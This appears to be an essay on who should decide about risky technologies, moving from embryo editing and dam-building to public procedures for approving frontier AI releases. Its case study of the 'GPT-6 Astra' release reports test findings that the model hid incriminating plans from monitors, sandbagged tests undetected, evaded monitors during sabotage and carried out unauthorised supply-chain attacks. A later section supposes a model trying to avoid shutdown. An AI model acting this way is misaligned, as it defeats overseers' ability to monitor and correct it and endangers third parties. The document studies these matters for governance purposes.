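Another proposal is to give everyone a say in proportion to what they have at stake. According to the critique, it is doubtful that people should have equal rights to participate if those rights rest on interests, since some have far more at stake than others. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby (2020) ask whether the principle should cover people who are actually, probably or only possibly affected. They conclude that the weight of a person's vote on a decision should depend only on how much that decision affects her interests, whatever weight her votes have on other decisions.

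The valley's residents would be outvoted by about four to one even if votes were weighted by what each person has at stake. Each resident faces a one in 200 chance of dying, while the dam prevents about one death for every 50,000 other people, so a resident's vote would count for about 250 times as much as anyone else's. But there are only 1,000 residents, so they would have the equivalent of 250,000 votes against 999,000.

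Weighted voting produces this result because, if everyone votes according to their interests, it adds up the expected gains and losses, here twenty deaths prevented against five caused. Badano's objection to cost-effectiveness applies again, because the region would be treating a million people as one person who accepts a small loss for a larger gain. Weighting stops people with trivial interests from outvoting those with serious ones, but it doesn't protect a small group from a large one whose interests are also serious. The residents would need a different kind of influence for that, such as a right to safer terms or a veto that the assembly could override only for published reasons.

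### People who cannot take part

Some affected people could not vote even in Goodin's worldwide electorate. An embryo cannot consent to editing, and neither can any future children of the person it becomes. Gregg's answer is substituted judgement, in which someone represents a person who cannot choose for themselves. He gives the example of an infant in intensive care whose parents and doctors disagree about what is best. Each side may believe that only the other is putting its own interests ahead of the child's.

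In medicine, substituted judgement usually means choosing as the patient would have chosen. A daughter who knows her father hated hospitals can use that knowledge when he can no longer decide for himself. Nobody can know this about an embryo, because it has never wanted anything. A person deciding for it is judging what would be good for the future child, and will do so by their own values.

Gyngell and his colleagues suggest that gene editing benefits the resulting person overall unless its side effects make that person's life not worth living. Gregg replies that people disagree politically about what makes a life not worth living. The test also seems too lenient. If a careless edit left a child blind, the child could have a life well worth living and still have a strong complaint against the clinic.

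A better test comes from one of Gregg's notes, where he describes the dignity of future persons as their freedom to decide for themselves, which the present generation holds in trust. A trustee could approve a genetic edit that prevents a fatal brain disease, because a person must be alive and able to think to make any choices. The trustee should be more doubtful about an edit that parents want so that their child will become a violinist. The test doesn't settle how much risk to take for a healthier child, so the choice of trustee matters. Gregg does not say how to choose one, but it would make sense to appoint several people with different convictions, none of whom would profit from the decision.

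Habermas also has to let people speak for others, because nobody can gather everyone a rule affects. Participants imagine the points of view of absent people, including the unborn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, at the extreme, two people could do this on behalf of everyone else, which would hardly differ from one person thinking alone. This objection is strongest for the unborn, who can never correct their representatives, but it is also a reason to ask as many living people as possible.

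The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö denies that excluding distant generations breaches the all-affected principle. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, he argues that we cannot affect people who live several generations from now, apart from close descendants whom our ordinary concern already covers. A well-known argument supports something like this counterintuitive claim. Large decisions change who meets whom and when they have children, so who exists in 2300 depends on what we do now. Someone alive then could not complain that another decision would have made her better off, because under that decision she would never have been born.

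Even if people not yet born have no claim to a vote on a decision, their welfare still matters. A government that buried nuclear waste in containers sure to leak in 2300 would be doing something wrong, whoever lived nearby at the time. Decision-makers can take the welfare of later generations into account without pretending that those generations have authorised them.

### What dissenters may have to bear

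Dissenters, unlike the unborn, can speak for themselves, but the decision may still go against them. Gregg asks in a note how much space to leave for dissenters who are willing to make some sacrifice, and how great a sacrifice a society may reasonably expect. He says other writers have not addressed these questions, and he does not answer them either, beyond recommending loopholes and observing that dissenting groups' respect for the procedure depends partly on how much leeway they get.

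Whether a decision is acceptable to people who oppose it probably depends on what it makes them do or suffer. Someone who opposes germline editing may have to live in a country that allows it and pay taxes towards it, as pacifists pay for armies. Making her perform the procedure is a greater imposition, and an exemption can usually spare her with little burden on others. Physical danger is different because there is often no way to exempt one person. If a region floods a valley, for example, it can't spare the one household that voted against the plan.

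A society should therefore need a stronger justification for exposing dissenters to danger than for outvoting them, and should first do what it reasonably can to reduce the danger or help them avoid it. Whether dissenters share in the benefits also matters. The valley residents would have a weaker complaint if they also needed the water, and a stronger one if the region had already put its prison, landfill and chemical works in their valley.

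Gutmann and Thompson add that every decision should remain open to challenge, partly because new evidence may show that the losing side was right. They apply this even to irreversible decisions, and give the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example. Critics could not undo the invasion, but they could question whether the government had been justified and influence what it did next. That was worth doing, although it could not help the people the war had killed. A society therefore needs to do more of its debating beforehand when a decision is hard to reverse.

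### When everyone is at risk

Goodin's conclusion is easier to accept for a frontier AI model than for a dam, because the model could endanger people in every country. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even if all of them agreed to release a dangerous model, most of the people at risk would have had no say. No world authority exists that could ask them.

Gregg's three formulas give little help if taken literally. The "some" who think a release correct could be the developer's own employees. Most Americans might approve of a model that most Indians would reject. If everyone had to accept the decision, anyone on Earth could block a release, and a patient hoping for an AI-designed cure could block a delay. The developer has to do one or the other, so actual unanimity cannot be the standard.

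The terms that people in different positions could accept depend on the danger. If a model might cause human extinction, nearly everyone's life is at stake, including the lives of the people who built it, so weighting votes by that risk would make little difference. The benefits are less equal, since shareholders may become very rich, and someone with an incurable disease has more to gain from moving quickly than a healthy child does. If the danger is that criminals will use the model to attack hospitals, the patients are a limited group who bear much of the risk for everyone else's benefit. They could reasonably ask the developer to help secure hospital computers before the release.

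Schuster and Kilov describe a similar problem with self-driving cars. Human drivers sometimes protect themselves at a pedestrian's expense, but who gets hurt is largely a matter of chance. If a manufacturer programmed every car to favour its passengers, pedestrians as a group would face a systematic disadvantage. They argue that AI operating on such a scale becomes a form of governance and has to meet the same standards of legitimacy as other forms of governance.

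One paper argues that affected people could have two kinds of reason to accept a controversial decision by an AI system. One is that the system is likely to be morally right, as a surgeon is likely to be right about an operation. The other is that people settled how the system should decide by a fair procedure, as in an election. The paper examines three ways of training AI to follow human values, including crowdsourcing, which uses moral judgements gathered from large numbers of people. It concludes that none of the three gives dissenters either kind of reason, and contributing data to a system does not amount to authorising it.

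This criticism also applies to a developer that consults the public about a release and then decides for itself. The consultation would give a dissenter a political reason to accept the result only if it were part of a procedure that she could regard as having the right to decide.

### Justification without participation

An acceptable decision procedure might not need to involve ordinary people directly. On a rival view, decision-makers need only justify their decisions to the people affected, who can use courts, regulators and elections to challenge the justification and hold decision-makers to it. For example, most passengers are content to let a public agency certify an aircraft's design without a public vote.

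*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) treats a decision-maker that uses automated systems as accountable if it owes affected people a justification and may face a sanction when they find the justification inadequate. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan, the bank should explain how the system works and why it is suitable. The customer may still disagree, for example because she thinks it unfair to judge her by other borrowers' behaviour.

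If the bank's standards always prevailed, the explanation would be a formality, but if the customer's always did, anyone with unusual beliefs could defeat a sound system. Binns therefore turns to public reason, the idea that people should justify the rules they impose by principles that all reasonable people share. The bank could appeal to accuracy and equal treatment, but not to divine guidance. Binns acknowledges that people will still dispute which principles are shared, but the customer can at least appeal to something besides the bank's own policy.

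In Habermas's political theory, parliaments and officials make binding decisions, while citizens argue in the press, associations and everyday life. When the system works, their arguments reach parliament and shape its laws. Citizens can then see the law as their own work, even though they didn't vote on it. The political theorist William Scheuerman objects that Habermas never explains where in the institutions this happens. The objection is serious for AI because a company can release a model long before public concern has produced a law.

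Gutmann and Thompson also accept that representatives make most decisions. They think citizens may rely on experts who explain the basis of their conclusions in understandable terms, if there is independent reason to trust them, such as a good record or scrutiny by other experts. Officials may keep evidence secret if they can justify the secrecy and people can challenge the evidence later. An AI regulator could meet these conditions without a citizens' panel. It could withhold the details of a test involving biological weapons, publish its reasons for approving the model and let outside experts check the results.

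Direct participation is not always necessary. A regional assembly could legitimately dam a valley without a referendum if it listened to the residents, rehoused them and gave good reasons for the dam. But representatives can easily overlook people who are absent. In the early 1990s, Oregon had to ration health care for poor residents. A state commission ranked several hundred conditions and treatments, mainly by costs and benefits, and put capping a tooth well above removing an appendix. After an outcry, it held community meetings and revised the list. When legislators saw which treatments they would have to cut, they provided more money.

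Gutmann and Thompson regard this as a success for deliberation, though it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the meetings and how much from the outcry. They also consider it a serious fault that the rationing applied only to poor people, who were missing from the process. Wealthier citizens could discuss the list as members of a community, but they would not go without treatment themselves. A panel with seats reserved for people on the programme might have raised the objection sooner.

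Accountability after the event is also much less useful when the harm is severe. A bank can reconsider a loan, but a regulator cannot reverse an epidemic by fining the company whose model helped cause it. People at risk would need a chance to challenge the developer's reasons for releasing a model before it is released. People abroad are in the weakest position. If criminals use an American model to shut down a hospital in Nairobi, its patients cannot vote out the officials who allowed the release, and may not have known about the decision. A regulator could let foreign governments and hospitals submit objections and commit itself to answering them. This would give the patients some influence, though less than a vote.

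## How a combined procedure would work for an AI decision

Hospitals, whether in Nairobi or New York, had no formal way to object before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI had concluded that Astra could break into well-protected computer systems without human help, and it restricted the strongest of these abilities before release. The company published much of its evidence, so we can work out what experts, citizens and a public body could each have contributed.

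### What OpenAI decided

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Management also briefs the committee on the safety tests for major releases, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

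On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra would reach this level. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Astra then got a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws, but it might have seen some of them in training, so OpenAI built a new benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. Astra exploited these far more often than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. When experts tested it against a well-defended browser, it worked out how to run commands on a computer whose user had only opened a file. On 1 September OpenAI announced that the model was Critical.

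The evidence about safeguards was mostly encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave the models very hard tasks and placed decoy security systems nearby, which they could attack instead. Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The public version refuses advanced requests, such as writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable, and only a small group of testers initially had access to its full abilities (eWeek, *GPT-6 Astra*).

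OpenAI also disclosed reasons for doubt. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When researchers told it to, Astra could deliberately do badly in a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in these tests did not establish that the model was reliable elsewhere. On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI had found Astra better at staying within its authority. Both findings may be right, since the tests were different,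 but they give different impressions of how safe the model was.

OpenAI justified the release by saying that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its engineers could measure how often the safeguards failed, but the company alone judged whether they kept other people safe enough.

### Four questions in one decision

A public procedure would separate several questions that OpenAI's sentence combines: what the model can do, how much risk is tolerable, who should bear the risk and who should get the benefits, and who has the right to decide.

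Experts should answer the factual questions. They would estimate how often Astra's safeguards fail, how many criminals would try to get round them and how much damage an attack would do. They would also estimate the effects of holding the model back. Security teams would lose a tool for finding flaws before criminals do, and if a rival was about to release a similar model, a delay might reduce the danger for only a few months. OpenAI's engineers know Astra best, but their tests disagree with AISI's, which is a good reason for people the company did not choose to make the final estimate. The public might also trust such people more. Rose cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts over the federal government and industry to deal with AI guardrails.

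Citizens should say how much risk is tolerable. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* similarly argues that assemblies are well suited to judging what risks a society should bear to achieve its goals, because this takes slow discussion and does not usually require members to diagnose an urgent technical incident. Members would need to hear about benefits as well as dangers. In *Deciding How to Respond*, Fourie (2025) criticizes the EU AI Act for having no mechanism to assess AI's benefits to society alongside its risks. A panel that heard only from victims of cyberattacks would probably set a stricter limit than one that also heard from a hospital whose staff had used a model like Astra to repair its software.

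The panel would have to set its limit in advance, for a whole class of models. OpenAI declared Astra Critical on a Tuesday and released it that Thursday, so nobody could have convened a panel in between. The members would also have to define the harm before the experts estimated its probability. For example, they would have to decide whether an attack that closes a hospital for a week without killing anyone counts as grave, because counting it could greatly increase the estimate.

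Decisions about who gets access to a model belong partly to citizens and partly to a public body. OpenAI gave Astra's full abilities to testers first and planned to extend them to other people doing defensive work, which is sensible because it lets defenders fix flaws before attackers find them. But a small hospital with no security staff may never apply for access, and criminals could still attack it using another model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also stop legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A citizens' panel with seats reserved for vulnerable organisations could say who should get access first and how much inconvenience is acceptable to prevent misuse. A public body could then turn the panel's answers into published criteria and apply them to each applicant.

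Only a legislature can settle who has authority over the release. It could give an agency the power to block a model, which no American agency had over Astra in September 2026, and require the agency to publish its reasons and answer objections. It could also turn the panel's limit into law, as Parliament did with the Warnock Committee's fourteen-day limit. The panel would then be advising elected representatives instead of ruling over people who had not chosen it, which would answer most of Lafont's objection. Deliberation in Fourie's scheme also ends in a "decision space", where somebody makes the final decision and is accountable for it.

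### An invented example

Suppose an American agency has this power and a developer wants to release a model like Astra. The numbers below are invented. A citizens' panel has defined a grave incident as a cyberattack that kills more than fifty people, and would tolerate a 0.5% chance per year that the release causes one, or an average of one incident every 200 years. Five independent experts estimate the chance at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.9% and 2%.

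The experts and the citizens have each answered their own question, but the agency still doesn't know whether to allow the release because three experts put the risk below the limit and two put it above. The developer then offers a version without the strongest hacking functions, and every expert halves their risk estimate.

| How the agency combines the estimates | Full version | Restricted version |
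|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle estimate) | 0.3%: release | 0.15%: release |
| Average | 0.7%: withhold | 0.35%: release |
| Highest estimate | 2%: withhold | 1%: withhold |

Averaging makes mathematical sense if the agency thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. The overall chance of an incident is then the average of the five estimates, 0.7%. But the most worried expert contributes 0.4 points of that, so one person can block a model by giving a high enough estimate. The median avoids this problem, since it would still be 0.3% if she had said 20%. But the agency would then take no account of how dangerous she thinks the model is, even if she is the only one who understands it. Using the highest estimate gives her a veto, and the more experts the agency consults, the more likely it is that one of their estimates will exceed the limit.

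If the agency knew which experts had made accurate forecasts in the past, it could give them more weight. This works for weather forecasters, who make a prediction every day, but grave incidents are too rare. The chance of ten years without an incident is 97% if the true risk is 0.3% per year, and still 82% if it is 2%. After a decade, the agency would therefore still know little about which expert was right.

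To choose a rule, the agency would have to consider whether it would be worse to release a model that turns out to be dangerous or to withhold a safe one that would have helped hospitals defend themselves. Someone who cares much more about avoiding the first mistake has a reason to give more weight to the worried experts. Which mistake is worse is a value judgement, like the 0.5% limit, so the citizens should make it too. If the agency chose the rule after seeing the estimates, it could pick whichever one gave the answer it wanted.

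The citizens' panel should therefore state how certain it wants to be as well as how much risk it would tolerate. It might require at least four of the five experts to put the risk below 0.5%. The full version would fail this test because only three experts put its risk that low, while the restricted version would pass with four. The citizens may also disagree about how much risk to tolerate. If their answers ranged from zero to 3% and the 0.5% limit is the median, whoever chose to use the median should explain why.

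OpenAI faced the same problem with the real model. In August it treated its inability to rule out the Critical level as a reason for stricter controls, which is close to acting on the highest estimate. In September it released Astra despite its doubts about monitoring. The change may have been justified, because the company had strengthened its safeguards. But *Path to Astra* presents test results as evidence and gives no yearly probability of harm, so outsiders could not have compared the risk with a limit even if a panel had set one.

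### Four proposals for involving the public

Several existing proposals contain parts of this procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on superintelligence that would stay in place until both scientists and the public were satisfied. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, proposes that a global citizens' assembly influence the pace of development. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, which Landemore published a month earlier, describes how a global consultation might work. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes letting a council of citizens choose among "constitutions", the documents that set out the values and directives an AI model should follow. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to bring citizens'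 deliberation into international AI governance.

| Proposal | Who convenes | Who informs | What people decide | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Nobody named | Scientists, by reaching a consensus | Whether to lift a ban on superintelligence | A prohibition, of no specified legal form |
| Landemore and Tang, with Landemore's earlier plan | AI companies at first, then the UN for the final assembly | Evaluators inside companies; other participants | What AI is for and how fast it should advance | Reputation, and loss of access to joint research or chips |
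| Frazier | Not specified; a federal testing centre could recall the council | Government and industry experts | Three acceptable constitutions | Eligibility for federal contracts |
| Citizens' Track on AI | Local communities and global organisers | Organisers, using a shared toolkit now in preparation | What to tell governments and the UN | Nothing yet |

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on systems that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build such systems "safely and controllably", along with "strong public buy-in". The institute's website counts 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from an identical petition by another group. Because both conditions must be met, either group could keep the ban in place, the public if it did not want the technology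 and scientists if they thought it would end in disaster. Requiring both seems reasonable if a mistake could cause human extinction.

But the *Statement* doesn't say who would judge when either condition is met. Pollsters might claim to measure public buy-in, and they have already found it lacking. According to *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the *Statement* and 5% support for the status quo. Austin cites another poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. If a citizens' panel later disagreed with the polls, supporters and opponents of the ban could each cite the result they preferred.

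Consensus is an even harder condition to meet. The five experts in the example gave estimates that differed by a factor of twenty, so there would be no consensus even if every citizen agreed to go ahead. The wording also requires agreement that the work "will" be safe, whereas the panel only wanted the risk to be small. A few determined dissenters could keep the ban in place indefinitely. Signatories could reply that the people who want to build something so dangerous should have to convince the doubters. They could also say that the *Statement* was never meant as a detailed policy, since its stated purpose is to publicize how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. That is a fair reply, but someone would still have to design the procedure. Astra is not superintelligence, so the ban would not have covered its release.

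### Pacing as a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang are more concerned with why developers and governments don't slow down even when they say they would like to. They compare the situation to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the others would then go hungry. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will go after the hare.

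Suppose a developer values a shared slowdown at 4, racing at 3 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone at 0. If it thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, it can expect 4*p* from slowing down and 3 from racing, so it should slow down only if *p* is above 75%. Anything that makes the rival more trustworthy can therefore change the developer's decision, even without a world government to force it to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing ahead of a rival that had slowed down would be worth more than 4, perhaps 5, so the developer would do better to race however much it trusted the rival.

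Landemore and Tang think that verification and a witness whom all sides believe could provide the necessary trust. Verification has begun. In September Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators continuing access to its systems, much like an employee's, and OpenAI made the same pledge within hours. These embedded evaluators could see more than outsiders who test a finished model for a few weeks. In Astra's case, they might have watched the company decide which internal work to pause, and checked whether the published tests were typical of the unpublished ones.

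But the companies hire these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply. Landemore and Tang argue that such an arrangement cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They therefore want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. A combined procedure could use both the evaluators and a citizens' assembly. A public agency would choose and pay the evaluators, and the assembly would set the risk thresholds they apply.

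Landemore's earlier plan has three stages. AI companies would first ask people around the world, through their chatbots, what they want from AI and what it should never do, and produce a draft "global constitution" within months. Participants would then discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could approve, amend or replace the draft. Anthropic's use of an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week is some evidence that the first stage is practical. No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but face some consequences for ignoring.

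This plan would reach people outside the United States who may be at risk from American models but have no vote there. Landemore acknowledges that people who use chatbots do not represent humanity, and she cites an *Economist* investigation that found leading models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person surveyed in 88 countries. The companies would also be running a consultation about their own business, which Chwalisz already criticises them for doing on a smaller scale. Landemore hopes the UN would prevent the companies from owning the process, but its assembly would come last, and she admits there may not be time for it.

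The most serious difficulty is that the race may not be a stag hunt. Hendrix quotes President Trump telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he means it, he values a lead over China more than a shared slowdown, and proof that China had slowed down would only make racing more attractive. Amodei, who started the September discussion, thinks companies in democracies should slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows (Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026)). Landemore and Tang believe such a lead might ruin everyone, including the country that holds it. They may be right, but the assembly would first have to persuade governments of that, and a government that distrusts its rivals may also distrust an assembly that includes their citizens.

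Putting citizens in charge of a developer would give them power more directly. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested that a global citizens' assembly could replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board, according to Democracy Without Borders. Such an assembly could have stopped the release of Astra. However, Lafont's objection to binding panels would apply in full.

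### What could bind a developer

Frazier proposes using the government's spending power instead. A council of 100 Americans, chosen at random to represent the country, would serve for two years after a three-month course on AI. It would select three constitutions from those submitted by AI developers, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would check the submissions for serious risks and study how models trained on them behave, but would not choose between them. Developers could ignore the council's selection, but they would have to give up federal contracts that required one of the selected constitutions.

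Of the four proposals, this has the clearest division of work and the most practical incentive. Experts test the options and citizens choose among them. Few companies would want to lose the government as a customer, and Frazier expects other large customers to prefer the approved models too. The council would also meet long enough to learn from its mistakes, unlike a panel that disbands after a few weekends.

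The council's freedom would depend on the material it was given. Experts from government and industry would write its course, and if most of the submissions came from developers, its members might be choosing between documents that the companies already used. A bigger limitation is that a constitution governs how a model should behave, not whether a company should release it. The council could have said whether Astra should help a stranger test a hospital's security, but not that Astra was too dangerous to release. A model also does not always follow its instructions, as AISI's simulations suggest. Frazier himself expects the details to reveal flaws, perhaps fatal ones. Congress could adapt the idea by making federal contracts depend on a risk limit set by citizens, though this would not stop a company with enough private customers.

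The Citizens' Track on AI would work through existing institutions, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The campaign wants community assemblies and a global citizens' deliberation at the centre of such international work. Connected by Data, now the campaign's secretariat, had already described several forms this could take in *The role of citizens in AI governance* (2024). In one, regional panels would meet before a summit and send delegates to present their conclusions. In another, a randomly selected global assembly would sit alongside assemblies that communities organised themselves.

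Its main attraction is that it could include places where no frontier developer operates and where people may have different worries about AI. A community assembly in Kampala would not need to wait for an American company to invite it. The UN panel could supply the facts while citizens discussed which risks were tolerable, as in the Astra example. But the panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do, and the citizens would have no decision on a particular model to influence. Assemblies that communities organise themselves may also attract people who are already interested in AI, so a delegate could not claim to speak for everyone in the region.

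No government or developer had adopted any of the four proposals by December 2026. The embedded evaluators have got furthest, although Landemore and Tang consider them insufficient on their own. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised these evaluators access, and METR has already examined some of Anthropic's internal data. In July the Citizens' Track sent recommendations for the next UN dialogue, and in September it held workshops to design its toolkit for community assemblies.

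## Where the transfer from biomedicine to AI breaks down

A lack of political will could stop all four proposals, but the idea behind them might also work for medicine and fail for AI. Gregg's argument needs four premises: that people's values do not converge, that society must make a binding decision anyway, that people can agree on a procedure, and that a fair procedure makes its result legitimate. Seven differences between medicine and frontier AI put one or more of these premises in doubt. Some are practical obstacles that a designer with enough time, money and legal power could remove. Others would remain even then, so they count against the argument itself.

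### Questions that have a right answer

Gregg's first premise is about questions on which nobody can show who is right. It does not apply to whether a company can shut down a model that is trying to avoid shutdown, because the answer to that can be shown. Even a 90 to 10 vote by an assembly that the model is controllable would not make it safer.

Gregg has a good reply, because medical decisions also mix facts and values. Unlike most medicines, some cancer drugs were too toxic to test on healthy adults before doctors began using them. Two patients may agree on how often such a drug causes serious harm and how often it shrinks a tumour, yet only one may decide to take it. Gregg concludes that how much risk is acceptable depends on people's values. The same is true of the risk of losing control of a model.

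Cancer patients, however, have figures from earlier patients. Nobody can run a trial in which a hundred societies release a dangerous model, and specialists' estimates differ widely. A society may have to decide while the facts are still in dispute. It would be a mistake to treat this dispute like the one about embryos, because further testing might settle it, whereas no experiment will establish the moral standing of an embryo. If another six months of testing would have shown who was right, opponents of a release can object that the decision came too early, an objection that opponents of embryo research could not make about Parliament's vote.

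This difference doesn't defeat the argument, because a regulator can require a developer to run every useful test first and can tell citizens how uncertain the experts still are. But Gregg says people lack an independent standard, and on controllability there is one. A procedure that kept approving models that then escaped their developers' control would be bad, however fairly it treated everyone. For AI, at least, Gregg needs something like Estlund's requirement that the procedure do better than chance.

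### No way to refuse

When a public body allows a medical treatment, each patient usually still decides whether to have it. Parliament allowed mitochondrial donation, but no woman has to use it. Gregg counts informed consent as part of fairness, because a patient who helps to decide her own treatment has a reason to trust the people treating her. When a company releases a dangerous model, the people at risk make no such choice. Gregg's fourth premise may therefore seem plausible in medicine only because patients can refuse.

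Some biomedical decisions also affect people who cannot opt out. A child cannot refuse a clinic's edits to the embryo. People who lived near Harvard in 1976 could not have avoided a bacterium that escaped from its laboratory, yet the Cambridge board earned the respect of George Wald, who opposed the research. Frontier AI resembles a laboratory more than a treatment. But its risks are harder to escape, because a worried Cambridge resident could have moved to another town, with some difficulty, while moving would not protect anyone from a global catastrophe.

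It is not obvious what would make it wrong for experts to choose the values that an AI system follows. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider two objections. One is that it would give some people illegitimate authority over others, and the other is that it would illegitimately coerce some people. They find the coercion objection more promising, but think it depends on at least four conditions: the choice of values can actually coerce users, the coercion is illegitimate, a democratic procedure can justify it, and rule by experts cannot prevent it.

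Gregg's theory is mainly about when people should obey a decision they dislike. It does not fit well when criminals use an AI model to endanger a hospital patient, because she isn't a user and nobody is ordering her to do anything. Her complaint is no weaker, since she cannot avoid the harm by obeying. Even if a procedure gives people reason to obey a decision, it does not follow that the procedure entitles others to endanger them.

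For limited dangers, a designer can offer partial substitutes for refusal, such as paying hospitals to secure their computers before a release. No design can let people opt out of a catastrophe that would affect everyone. Gregg's fourth premise therefore needs a ceiling on risk. A fair procedure can justify imposing some risk on people who voted against it, as every society does with traffic and power stations, but it can't justify every risk a majority might choose. Gregg already says that no referendum may permit slavery, and he could also rule out grave risks above a certain level. A citizens' panel could then choose any limit below that ceiling. The ceiling would need a moral defence, because it wouldn't restrain a majority that could raise it at will.

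### Losing for good

Gregg writes that people who lose under a procedure "may even prevail in a future procedural exercise". That chance is part of why it is reasonable for them to accept the procedure, as his third premise requires. The chance is already weak for germline editing, but the parliament that might reverse its decision would still exist. An AI catastrophe could leave nobody to hold the next vote, or nobody able to enforce the result.

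One answer is to prefer the option that people can reverse. A regulator can lift a pause, but some people may die while it lasts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model would save 10,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research. It also has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 100 million people, or 100,000 deaths on average. A year of testing would remove 80% of the danger, and each further year would remove half of what was left.

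| Year of delay | Expected deaths that testing prevents | Deaths that the delay causes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| Second | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Third | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The first year of delay clearly saves more lives than it loses, the second saves about as many as it loses, and the third loses more than it saves. A pause should therefore have an end date, so that anyone who wants to extend it has to make a new case. The table includes only deaths, though. A disaster on that scale might also destroy the institutions through which people correct their mistakes, whereas a society that has paused for too long can still vote to end the pause. That is a good reason to give extra weight to pausing, although for patients who die in the second year the loss is also permanent.

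A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one after publishing the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. People in the industry often describe such wide access as "democratising AI". In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish this from democratising the governance of AI, and argue that a democratic decision to limit access takes precedence. To be effective, that decision would have to come before anyone can copy the weights.

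People also need to be able to object in time. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public should have ways to contest decisions collectively, to guard against erroneous, exclusionary and arbitrary ones. If a developer can withdraw a model, people could contest its release afterwards. Otherwise, a regulator would have to publish the developer's case and hear objections before the release.

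The voting rule could also depend on whether the harm is reversible. Gregg notes that American criminal juries must be unanimous. A society might require two-thirds of a panel or legislature to approve an irreversible risk but only half to approve a temporary pause. This would give opponents of irreversible risks more protection, but they would still have no second chance if they lost. One of Gregg's reasons for expecting losers to accept the result therefore doesn't apply to the most serious harms.

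### Secrets and the bird flu papers

Developers keep some information secret because it would help criminals or competitors. This secrecy prevents panels from deliberating well about evidence they can't see and the public from judging developers' reasons. It therefore conflicts with Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition. It also conflicts with Gregg's fourth premise, since a procedure that hides evidence from its participants is hardly fair.

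Biologists faced the first problem in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads in humans. The original virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, but did not pass from person to person. The research might help scientists prepare for a pandemic or help someone start one. The teams had sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

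The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed the papers. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* records that the board had 25 voting members, with expertise in fields from microbiology to law enforcement and scientific publishing, and that 15 federal agencies took part without a vote. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that neither journal publish its paper in full. Its main reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the likely benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of birds did not justify the security risk. Under the recommendation, the journals could print the papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments, and authorised researchers would receive those details. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian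 influenza mutation experiments* calls the request unprecedented in scientific research.

In March 2012 the board changed its advice after considering revised papers and new information. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and supported publishing Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full within a few months. By then it was clear that nobody had a workable system for sharing the details with only some researchers.

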